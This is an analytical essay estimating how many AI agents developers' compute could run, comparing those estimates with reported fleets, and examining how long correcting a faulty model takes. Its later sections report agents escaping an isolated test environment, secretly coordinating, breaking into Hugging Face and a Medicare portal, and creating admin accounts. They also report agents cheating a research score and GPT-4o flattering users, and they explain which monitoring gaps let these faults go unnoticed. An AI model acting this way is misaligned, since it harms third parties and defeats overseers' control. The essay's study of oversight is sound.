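The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is the weakest input here. That is about 3,000 words, much longer than most chatbot replies, so it is plausible only if the average message involves a lot of hidden reasoning. At 1,000 tokens per message, the total would be only 5 trillion.

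The two methods also measure different things, since one estimates what the chips could produce and the other estimates what they were already producing, mostly for chat users. If both estimates are right, OpenAI had little spare capacity, and putting all of its digital workers on other tasks would have meant switching off ChatGPT.

Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 tokens per human day gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubts. Epoch AI therefore also used GPT-5's token counts on METR's software tasks. These come to 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day of human work, so the same 19 trillion tokens would supply 2.4 to 24 million workers.

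On the METR tasks, GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinking at 380 words a minute. This implies that q, the useful work in one AI token relative to one human token, is roughly 0.03 to 0.3.

Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the estimate from the METR tasks alone, since the geometric mean of 2.4 and 24 million is 7.6 million. Weighting that equally with the other approach's 80 million would give a geometric mean of about 25 million. The post leaves the exact weighting to its published code, but in effect the median depends mostly on software tasks.

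### The brain as a yardstick

Earlier work on AI timelines often divided a stock of computing power by the computing power of a brain, usually taken to be 1e15 FLOP a second. That number comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four estimation methods, and concluded that 1e15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

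OpenAI's 1e25 FLOP a day is about 1.2e20 FLOP a second, enough for about 116,000 human brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. The post describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as large. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million. The post's subtitle, which says OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions" of digital workers, doesn't match 7 million either. The factor and the subtitle may both be left over from a draft with a higher median.

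The two estimates also assume different working hours. The 116,000 brains run all day and night, while Epoch AI's digital workers each do an eight-hour day. Counted in eight-hour days, the brains are equivalent to about 350,000 workers, which shrinks the gap to 7 million to a factor of 20.

Most of that gap comes from how little computing a language model uses. At 8.4 tokens a second, GPT-5 would need 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than Carlsmith's figure for a brain. At the rate the METR tasks imply, 28 to 278 tokens a second, it would still need 6 to 360 times less. This is probably partly because language models need far less computing than a brain to do this kind of work, and partly because they do only some of what a brain does. Carlsmith's figure is for a system that could match people at everything, which GPT-5 can't do.

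The number is also very uncertain. One of Carlsmith's methods, which adds up the signalling between neurons, gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP a second, so OpenAI's chips would supply from 35 million workers down to 3,500. Steven Byrnes prefers 1e14, which would give 3.5 million workers from the same chips, half of Epoch AI's median.

Comparing chips with the human brain is therefore more useful for estimating how many human workers the same chips could one day match with better software than for measuring what GPT-5 can do.

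### What the 7 million covers

The 7 million figure covers only tasks that the AI can already do. Epoch AI expects the number to become more meaningful as AI can do more tasks, and then to serve as a lower bound on economic impact, because AI systems will also do things no person can. Until then, 7 million workers who can all do the same limited set of tasks would soon run out of suitable work in many companies.

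For scale, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and the leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people. A small share of 7 million AI workers would outnumber all the human researchers at the AI developers, if the AI could do their work. The world's working population is several hundred times larger than 7 million, so Epoch AI doesn't think this many AI workers could cause explosive economic growth by themselves.

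The calculation also leaves out reliability. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so a model can fail half its attempts at a task that counts as within its reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 7 million workers attempts eight one-hour tasks a day, half the attempts fail, and a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt. The accepted work then equals that of 3.5 million workers, and the checking occupies about 1.2 million people.

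Checking an AI's work can also cost more than running the AI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. At $75 an hour, ten minutes of checking by an engineer costs $12.50.

The number of workers doesn't determine how fast each one works. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second would take between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours. Measured by thinking speed, that copy is six times as fast as a person, but it would finish the harder tasks hours after the person.

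### Common counting errors

The 19 trillion tokens a day already include those that the chips generate at night. Multiplying Epoch AI's 7 million AI workers by three because AI can work while people sleep would count the night hours twice and inflate the estimate to 21 million.

Multiplying by 4.2 is correct when the starting number counts agents running at the same moment, because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on the AI chips that manufacturers ship from 2025 to 2027, a figure that appears in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. They convert this to about 140 to 700 million employees.

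Li and Bye's factor is 4.2 because it includes weekends. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI compares a day of AI output with a human workday, so its 7 million would be about 10 million in Li and Bye's unit.

Some estimates make the opposite mistake and ignore that chips can run around the clock. The blog post *Compute as People* calculates from API prices that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. The world had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million hours of work every hour, which the post equates with 8 million workers, or about 1% of the world's knowledge workers. But the chips would run 168 hours a week, so they would do the work of about 34 million full-time employees, or 3.4% of knowledge workers.

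Mixing up input and output tokens causes larger errors, because agents read far more than they write. *Compute as People* cites figures from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, where agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000 in an eight-hour run. At 240,000 tokens per human day, that run is worth about two human days if only output is counted and 123 if input is included.

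Epoch AI's check on its estimate may have this problem. The check compares OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day with the 35 trillion or so that Epoch says Google's models generate. According to a footnote, the Google figure comes from a report that its models processed 980 trillion tokens a month, which probably includes input. If so, Google's output was much lower than 35 trillion, and the comparison is weak evidence that 19 trillion is about right.

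Converting tokens into workers can count an agent's speed twice. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, from early 2026, defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. The author estimates that the world's inference chips could support 6.8 million of them, then multiplies that number by 10 to 100 for work on code and documents, expecting agents to be that much more productive than people at it.

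At 100 tokens a second, such an agent writes 12 times as fast as a person thinks by Epoch AI's baseline, so speed alone could account for the lower end of that multiplier. Multiplying is defensible here because the author counts each fast agent as a single worker. If the total output had already been divided by a human thinking speed, multiplying would count the speed twice. The 6.8 million is the number of agents that could run at once, so it leaves out the extra work they could do on nights and weekends. Including that work would raise the figure to about 28 million.

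The other mistake is to treat a faster copy as a more capable one. Running a copy ten times as fast doesn't enable it to do a task that it fails at normal speed, but it does allow ten attempts in the same time. That helps when software can recognise a correct result, for example by running a program's tests, and helps little when a person has to judge each attempt. Writing speed also matters less when the agent has to wait. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* cites research in which agents that operate desktop programs by clicking through menus need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, and concludes that these agents work no faster than a person.

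### One set of chips, seven definitions

To compare the published definitions of a worker on the same hardware, the table applies each one to OpenAI's 480,000 inference H100e in 2025, or to the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimates for that hardware. Every row counts eight-hour days. The results are new calculations except in the METR and thinking-speed rows.

| What counts as one working day | Workers |
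|---|---|
| Eight hours of a brain at 1e15 FLOP a second (Carlsmith) | 350,000 |
| Four hours on an H100 (*Compute as People*) | 2.9 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million tokens (METR's tasks) | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Eight hours at 100 tokens a second (*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*) | 6.6 million |
| Eight hours of any agent (Li and Bye), here at 35 tokens a second | 19 million |
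| 499,000 output tokens (one run on RE-Bench) | 38 million |
| 240,000 tokens of thought (Epoch AI) | 80 million |

Five of the seven estimates fall between about 2 and 40 million, but they aren't independent. Four of them use the same 19 trillion tokens, and *Compute as People* and Epoch AI both take their cost per hour from METR's tasks. The RE-Bench estimate is probably too high, because agents' long contexts reduce the number of tokens the chips can write. An agent may also achieve more or less in an eight-hour run than a person would in eight hours.

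### Updating the estimate to late 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers was a year old by October 2026. The simplest update scales it with the growth in chips, assuming that OpenAI's inference chips grew at the same rate as the world's. The 2.6-fold growth in computing power from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* would give 18 million workers, and the 3.3-fold trend from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* would give 23 million. Li's 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents would give 32 million.

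The highest of these depends on a model of chip performance. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Epoch AI models agents with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 chip achieved only about half the throughput Epoch AI's model predicts. The growth rate would be unaffected if older chips fall short by the same proportion. But newer chips often have less mature software, and if they fall further short as a result, the true growth was slower.

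Scaling by chips alone also assumes that the model stays the same, but GPT-5.5 costs customers three times as much per output token as GPT-5. If running costs rose in proportion and GPT-5.5 needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5, a year's growth in chips would give only 6 to 11 million workers, about as many as before. Those workers could do more kinds of work, though, so they would be worth more.

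The estimate is very different for tasks that GPT-5 could already do. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year. Multiplying 7 million GPT-5-level workers by both rates gives about 270 million a year later. The fall in price already includes the effect of better chips, so multiplying by the growth in chip performance as well would count it twice. The result is an upper estimate, because developers may have cut their profit margins, and prices for benchmark questions may have fallen faster than prices for long agent tasks.

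Newer data on tokens per task are scarce. SemiAnalysis has published what it spends on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for work such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Its figures suggest that eight hours of analyst work costs roughly $7 to $30, or 7 to 30 million tokens at an average price of about $1 per million across input and output. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 come to $8 to $80 for eight hours of human work.

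Nearly all of the 7 to 30 million tokens are input. At RE-Bench's ratio of input to output, the agents write about 120,000 to 510,000 tokens for a day of human work. At the ratio in the AgentX recordings, they write only 22,000 to 94,000. Even the higher range is well below the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, and it includes Epoch AI's 240,000 tokens of human thought. The gap with METR's tasks may exist because analyst work is easier or because newer models waste fewer tokens. The sample is one firm using AI for work that suits it, so these numbers can't be applied to the whole economy.

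Anthropic's revenue and the SemiAnalysis prices give an estimate that doesn't depend on counting tokens. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If customers had spent all of it on agent work at $7 to $30 per human day, they would have bought the work of 3 to 13 million people. Serving paying customers took 27% of Anthropic's compute, so using all of its chips this way would have supplied the work of 11 to 48 million. Subscribers often get more tokens per dollar than customers who pay API prices, which would raise these numbers. But most of the revenue came from other uses, so this is an estimate of capacity, not of work that agents did.

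Li and Bye's newer estimate covers the whole world and later chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye project memory shipments, convert them into GB300 equivalents, and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, 11 to 58 times as many as with the leading models.

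That gap is much larger than the factor of about four between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Profit may explain part of it. Epoch AI lists the cost of an agent-hour among the inputs. If Li and Bye took that cost from API prices, their estimate treats the developer's profit as a computing cost and so gives too few agents.

A developer with a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run 3 to 17 million agents on its leading model, equal to the working hours of 14 to 72 million full-time employees. This comparison counts only hours, so an agent that writes 20 tokens a second counts the same as one that writes 200. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centres could keep the chips from running until after the end of 2027.

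## Checking the estimates against agents now running

Developers report running far fewer agents than the millions that Li and Bye's figures imply. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a report on Anthropic's September post.

### What Anthropic counts

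The 30,000 figure covers one internal platform, so it excludes any agents that Anthropic's staff run elsewhere and all those that customers run. Customers' agents probably outnumber the internal ones. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, average 20 hours a week, so every million users would keep about 120,000 sessions open at any moment.

The count also doesn't measure how fast the agents work, but another of Anthropic's numbers helps estimate it. Its monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. Spread over 30,000 agents, that is one decision per agent about every 80 seconds. If each decision is one request to the model with 444 output tokens, the median in the AgentX recordings, the average agent writes between 5 and 6 tokens a second, compared with the 35 used in the hardware estimates. So many of the agents were probably waiting for a test,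 an experiment or a person at any given moment. This calculation is rough because the billion decisions may include those of agents on other platforms.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI publishes its agents' total running time instead of the number of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. The August figure equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday and includes subagents that other agents started, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Because it measures only running time, three agent-workdays may produce less research than three human workdays.

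At 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per working day, each researcher has the equivalent of about one agent running around the clock. OpenAI would need roughly 29,000 researchers to reach Anthropic's 30,000 agents at that rate, but the leading AI developers together employ around 10,000 people. Either Anthropic's staff use agents much more heavily or the two companies count differently, for example if Anthropic includes agents that are open but idle.

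OpenAI's post doesn't give the size of the research organisation, so nobody outside can convert the ratio into a number of agents. The ratio also leaves out customers, other departments and some of the tools that researchers use. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) shows how unevenly people across the company use agents. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. Sixty agent-hours is equivalent to 2.5 agents running day and night, or 7.5 running through an eight-hour day.

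Spending is just as uneven. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that the median was about $150 in June and July. He guesses that it rose because researchers had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, some of the increase may come from a more expensive model rather than more agents.

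OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed, using an AI agent as the classifier. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Counting those tasks as done by agents alone would overstate what the agents can do.

### What outsiders have checked

Both companies report these figures about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

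The closest thing to an outside check came from METR in November 2026. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. METR was studying whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change came from AI. It didn't set out to audit the number of agents, so the 30,000 figure is still Anthropic's own unverified claim.

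METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger thezvi quotes an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with METR's view that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic did not publish parts of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

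A doubling would be a large effect for a fleet of this size. Anthropic's agents are fewer and much slower than the sped-up coders of AI 2027, which make algorithmic progress four times as fast. However, the two measures differ because METR looked at benchmark results, which depend on more than algorithms. The speed-up also may not extend to work that is hard to grade.

### The Bun rewrite

Fleet totals don't show how much each agent gets done. A project with a known size, duration and result is more useful for that. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

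Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Many of its crashes came from memory errors that the compiler for another language, Rust, would have caught. Sumner translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 workflows in Claude Code and, for much of the time, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Each workflow was a loop that took tasks from a list. One copy of Claude made a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once, so only about 16 were writing new code.

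Sumner tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full draft took about two days. None of the draft worked yet, so the agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and get Bun's existing tests to pass, which took most of the remaining time.

Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. He later listed 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, and says the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 older bugs.

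Outsiders can check much of this. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an individual's analysis of the project's history, counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust and 6,755 saved changes, close to Sumner's 1,009,272 and 6,778. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so Anthropic ships the new version to its users. The token counts and the cost come only from Sumner.

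He reports 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 72 billion cached input tokens, for about $165,000 at API prices. About 92% of the input was cached, close to the 91% in one of the AgentX tests.

The Bun project also gives a rate for converting tokens into human work. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At 250 working days each, that is 750 days, so the project used about 920,000 output tokens per day of human work. This is near the low end of Epoch AI's range from METR's tasks, 800,000 to 8 million, and almost four times Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

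In 11 days, 64 copies did 750 engineer-days of work, or about 68 a day. Each copy, running day and night, did about as much as one engineer does in an eight-hour day. Because the copies also worked weekends, each was equivalent to about 1.5 full-time employees, compared with 4.2 in Li and Bye's conversion. Half of the copies were reviewing, which lowers the average. These estimates depend on Sumner's guess at how long the engineers would have needed. If they had needed only six months, each copy would have done half as much.

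The task also suited agents unusually well. Unlike most software projects, it started with both a working program to copy and a test suite of about a million checks, written in a language that didn't have to change.

More chips wouldn't have made the project much faster. Early on, the copies ran commands that undid each other's unsaved work. Separate folders for every copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner split the copies across four folders. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times during testing. If all 64 copies ran throughout, they averaged about 11 tokens a second each, a third of the speed used in the hardware estimates.

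### Nine agents on a research problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a research project on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a question whose answer wasn't known in advance. The setup is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with training on correct answers.

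Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, each on its own computer, and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97. The agents used 800 agent-hours, about three-quarters of the 1,080 they would have used by running nonstop for five days, and the project cost about $18,000.

The success was narrower than the score suggests. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems, which they hadn't worked on. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved results by half a point, small enough to be noise. The agents also tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the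 teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Two of their own observations count against this. First, when all nine agents started from the same instructions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when each had a different starting point. Someone would have to supply many more distinct starting points for a thousand agents. Second, a single training run of the strong model took up to two hours, so ten experiments that each depend on the last could take most of a day, however many agents are available.

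Anthropic has released the code and data, so others can rerun the experiment. It also says it chose a problem with a single objective score because that made the work easy to automate, and most AI safety research has no such score.

### What an agent-hour costs

The $18,000 for 800 hours comes to about $22 an agent-hour. For Bun, the cost would have been $10 an agent-hour if 64 copies had run for all 11 days, a total of about 16,900 hours. The true hourly cost is higher because 64 was the peak.

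OpenAI's figures also give a lower limit. If a tenth of its researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 per researcher per day. Dividing by 24.8 agent-hours gives at least $38 per agent-hour.

The table shows the cost of running 30,000 agents all year at each of these rates, compared with the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, so the last column assumes that a seventh of the price pays for chips.

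| Source of the rate | Price per agent-hour | 30,000 agents for a year | Share of compute spending at full price | Share at a seventh of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun rewrite | at least $10 | $2.6 billion | 6% | 1% |
| Nine-agent project | $22 | $6 billion | 15% | 2% |
| OpenAI's researchers | at least $38 | $10 billion | 25% | 4% |

The last column is the better guide to how many chips the fleet uses. It is too low for the nine-agent project because the $18,000 includes the cost of training small models, which is unrelated to the profit on tokens. Token prices may include a larger profit than Anthropic's average, which would make the share even lower.

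If 30,000 agents use 1 to 4% of the compute, all of it could run roughly 0.8 to 3 million agents. The hardware method gives a higher ceiling of 5 to 8 million, assuming about two long-context agents per H100e for a leading model and the 2.3 to 3.8 million H100e that Anthropic's spending pays for.

The estimates differ by a factor of a few, which is modest given how different the methods' evidence is. The methods aren't fully independent, since the hardware method also relied on prices, but the comparison makes a ceiling in the millions believable. It also suggests that the hardware figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because agents in real projects use chips that a token count leaves out, such as those that run their experiments.

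Dean's forecast of 300,000 copies in early 2027 is only ten times Anthropic's fleet of 30,000 agents, and agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month. His forecast of 69 million tokens a second, however, is 200 to 400 times the 170,000 to 340,000 that 30,000 agents produce at 5.5 to 11 tokens a second each. A developer could therefore reach Dean's number of agents well before it reached his forecast for output.

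### Why the fleet is far below the ceiling

A developer with spare chips would run agents on any task worth more than the electricity. But Anthropic is short of chips, so the real cost of an internal agent-hour is the price a customer would have paid for it. At $22 an hour, an agent running day and night costs about $530 a day, almost as much as an engineer working eight hours at $75 an hour. The Bun work cost less, at about $220 for each day of human work, but only because the agents rarely needed a person to judge whether they were right.

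Failures raise the cost of useful work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, so the true rate could be lower. At 76%, a developer pays for about 1.3 attempts per success, plus the time someone spends finding the failures.

Work that agents can take over is also in short supply. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that software engineering accounts for about half of the actions agents take through tools, and each other field for a very small share. OpenAI finds that even in AI research, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents write. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's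 AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For the rest, each added agent also adds work for a person.

Human supervision may be the hardest limit to remove. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. With one engineer for every 64 agents, 30,000 agents would need about 470 engineers, which Anthropic could manage, but 5 million agents would need about 78,000. Most people supervise far fewer agents than Sumner did, and even the heaviest Codex users at OpenAI average two or three agents running around the clock.

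Software can do part of the supervising. A monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before it happens, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. This kind of monitoring can grow with the number of agents because it uses chips instead of staff. But it is designed to detect dangerous behaviour, so a harmless agent can still spend a week on the wrong problem.

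Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It already uses Claude to review proposed changes, and found that having it review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website claude.ai.

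## How long it takes to correct a faulty model

A monitor can block one agent's action within seconds, but the fault that caused the action stays in the weights. To correct the model, the developer has to notice the fault, find its cause, stop the model or restrict what it can do, retrain it, test the result and release it.

A developer that wants to limit the damage shouldn't follow that order. Faulty copies do harm only while they run, so a developer that stops the model first can take as long as it needs over the cause and the repair. Retraining time matters only if the faulty model keeps running during the repair. A simple formula covers both cases:

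days of full activity = days before the stop + share still running × days of repair

In an invented example, a developer starts repairing a model four days after a fault begins and needs 30 days to finish. If no copies run during the repair, the faulty model has four days of full activity. If every copy keeps running, it has 34 days. If the developer cuts activity to a tenth during the repair, the total is equivalent to seven days of full activity. Halving the repair time would prevent 15 days of activity if every copy kept running, but none if no copies ran.

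### How long faults go unnoticed

A fault that appears in ordinary conversations is the easiest kind to notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, about three days after the release began, it was clear to staff that something was wrong.

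Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. The fault was already in the weights by then, but it had little effect until millions of conversations ran on them.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were harder to catch. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

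Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to earlier that week, two to four days after the break-in began. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network, and on July 20 the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own.

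METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, or roughly 14,000 a day. About 700 of them took part in the attack, at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started for these tests.

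Activity peaked on July 11 and had mostly stopped by the end of July 13, after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. OpenAI didn't stop the attack, which ended six days before the alert. Only a developer that noticed within a day or two could have made it smaller.

The length of the whole episode depends on when the fault began, and OpenAI's chronology offers several candidates.

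| Event taken as the start | Date in 2026 | Days until OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known file that agents left on an internal server | April 20 | 90 |
| First message from one agent to others | May 12 | 68 |
| Agents reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI notices | May 26 | 54 |
| First alert from a monitoring tool | June 27 | 22 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins | July 11 | 8 |

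The May dates seem the most sensible starting point. OpenAI reports that it trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access, so the model may have learned to use them then. Counting from May, the window would be about two months, although the harm to Hugging Face took three days.

Other faults stayed hidden for longer. On June 18, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI found out about eight weeks later, in mid-August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the company, says OpenAI discovered the access during a review of earlier training and testing that followed the Hugging Face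 incident. The Australian government hadn't noticed either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

Anthropic's incidents followed the same pattern. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's July 21 disclosure prompted the search. Anthropic therefore took at most nine days to find the incidents once it began looking, after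 missing the earliest for months.

Anthropic had missed them because it wasn't monitoring that part of its work closely. It generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, and it says the largest gap was in evaluations run by outside companies. OpenAI had also left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. The delay in noticing a fault therefore seems to depend more on whether the developer monitors the place where it appears than on how subtle the fault is.

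Outsiders may not hear about a problem until well after the developer notices it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but it didn't email the Australian agency until September 10, about four weeks after finding the Medicare access. The message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency reported it to Australia's cyber security centre on September 15. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared early findings sooner. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had written about it in September. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

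### From noticing to stopping

Someone can notice a fault and still decide not to act. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using a server as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server, which became unavailable late on July 4. On July 5 responders took it offline after finding that agents had taken administrator control. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

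This is a problem for the advice to stop first and diagnose later. OpenAI stopped the tests for about two days, but it repaired the server and did not change the agents' behaviour. The leaders of the incident response didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating. A stop ends the window only if the developer keeps the model off until it knows what went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

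The response on July 19 was much faster. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. By July 20 nobody at the company could start that test.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work using the research model's family, and on July 25 it ended all training and inference for the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), which it had overlooked because the checkpoint handled little traffic. A developer can use many versions of a model on different projects, and OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find and stop the last one.

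Some effects also outlast the copies that caused them. Some of the agents active on July 19 ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents left behind. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 file repositories that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI stopped the GPT-4o update quickly because it still had the previous version. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began moving users back to the older version. This took about 24 hours because a faster switch could have made the service unstable. If the release and the withdrawal each took place gradually over a day, the update's total use was equivalent to about four days of full use.

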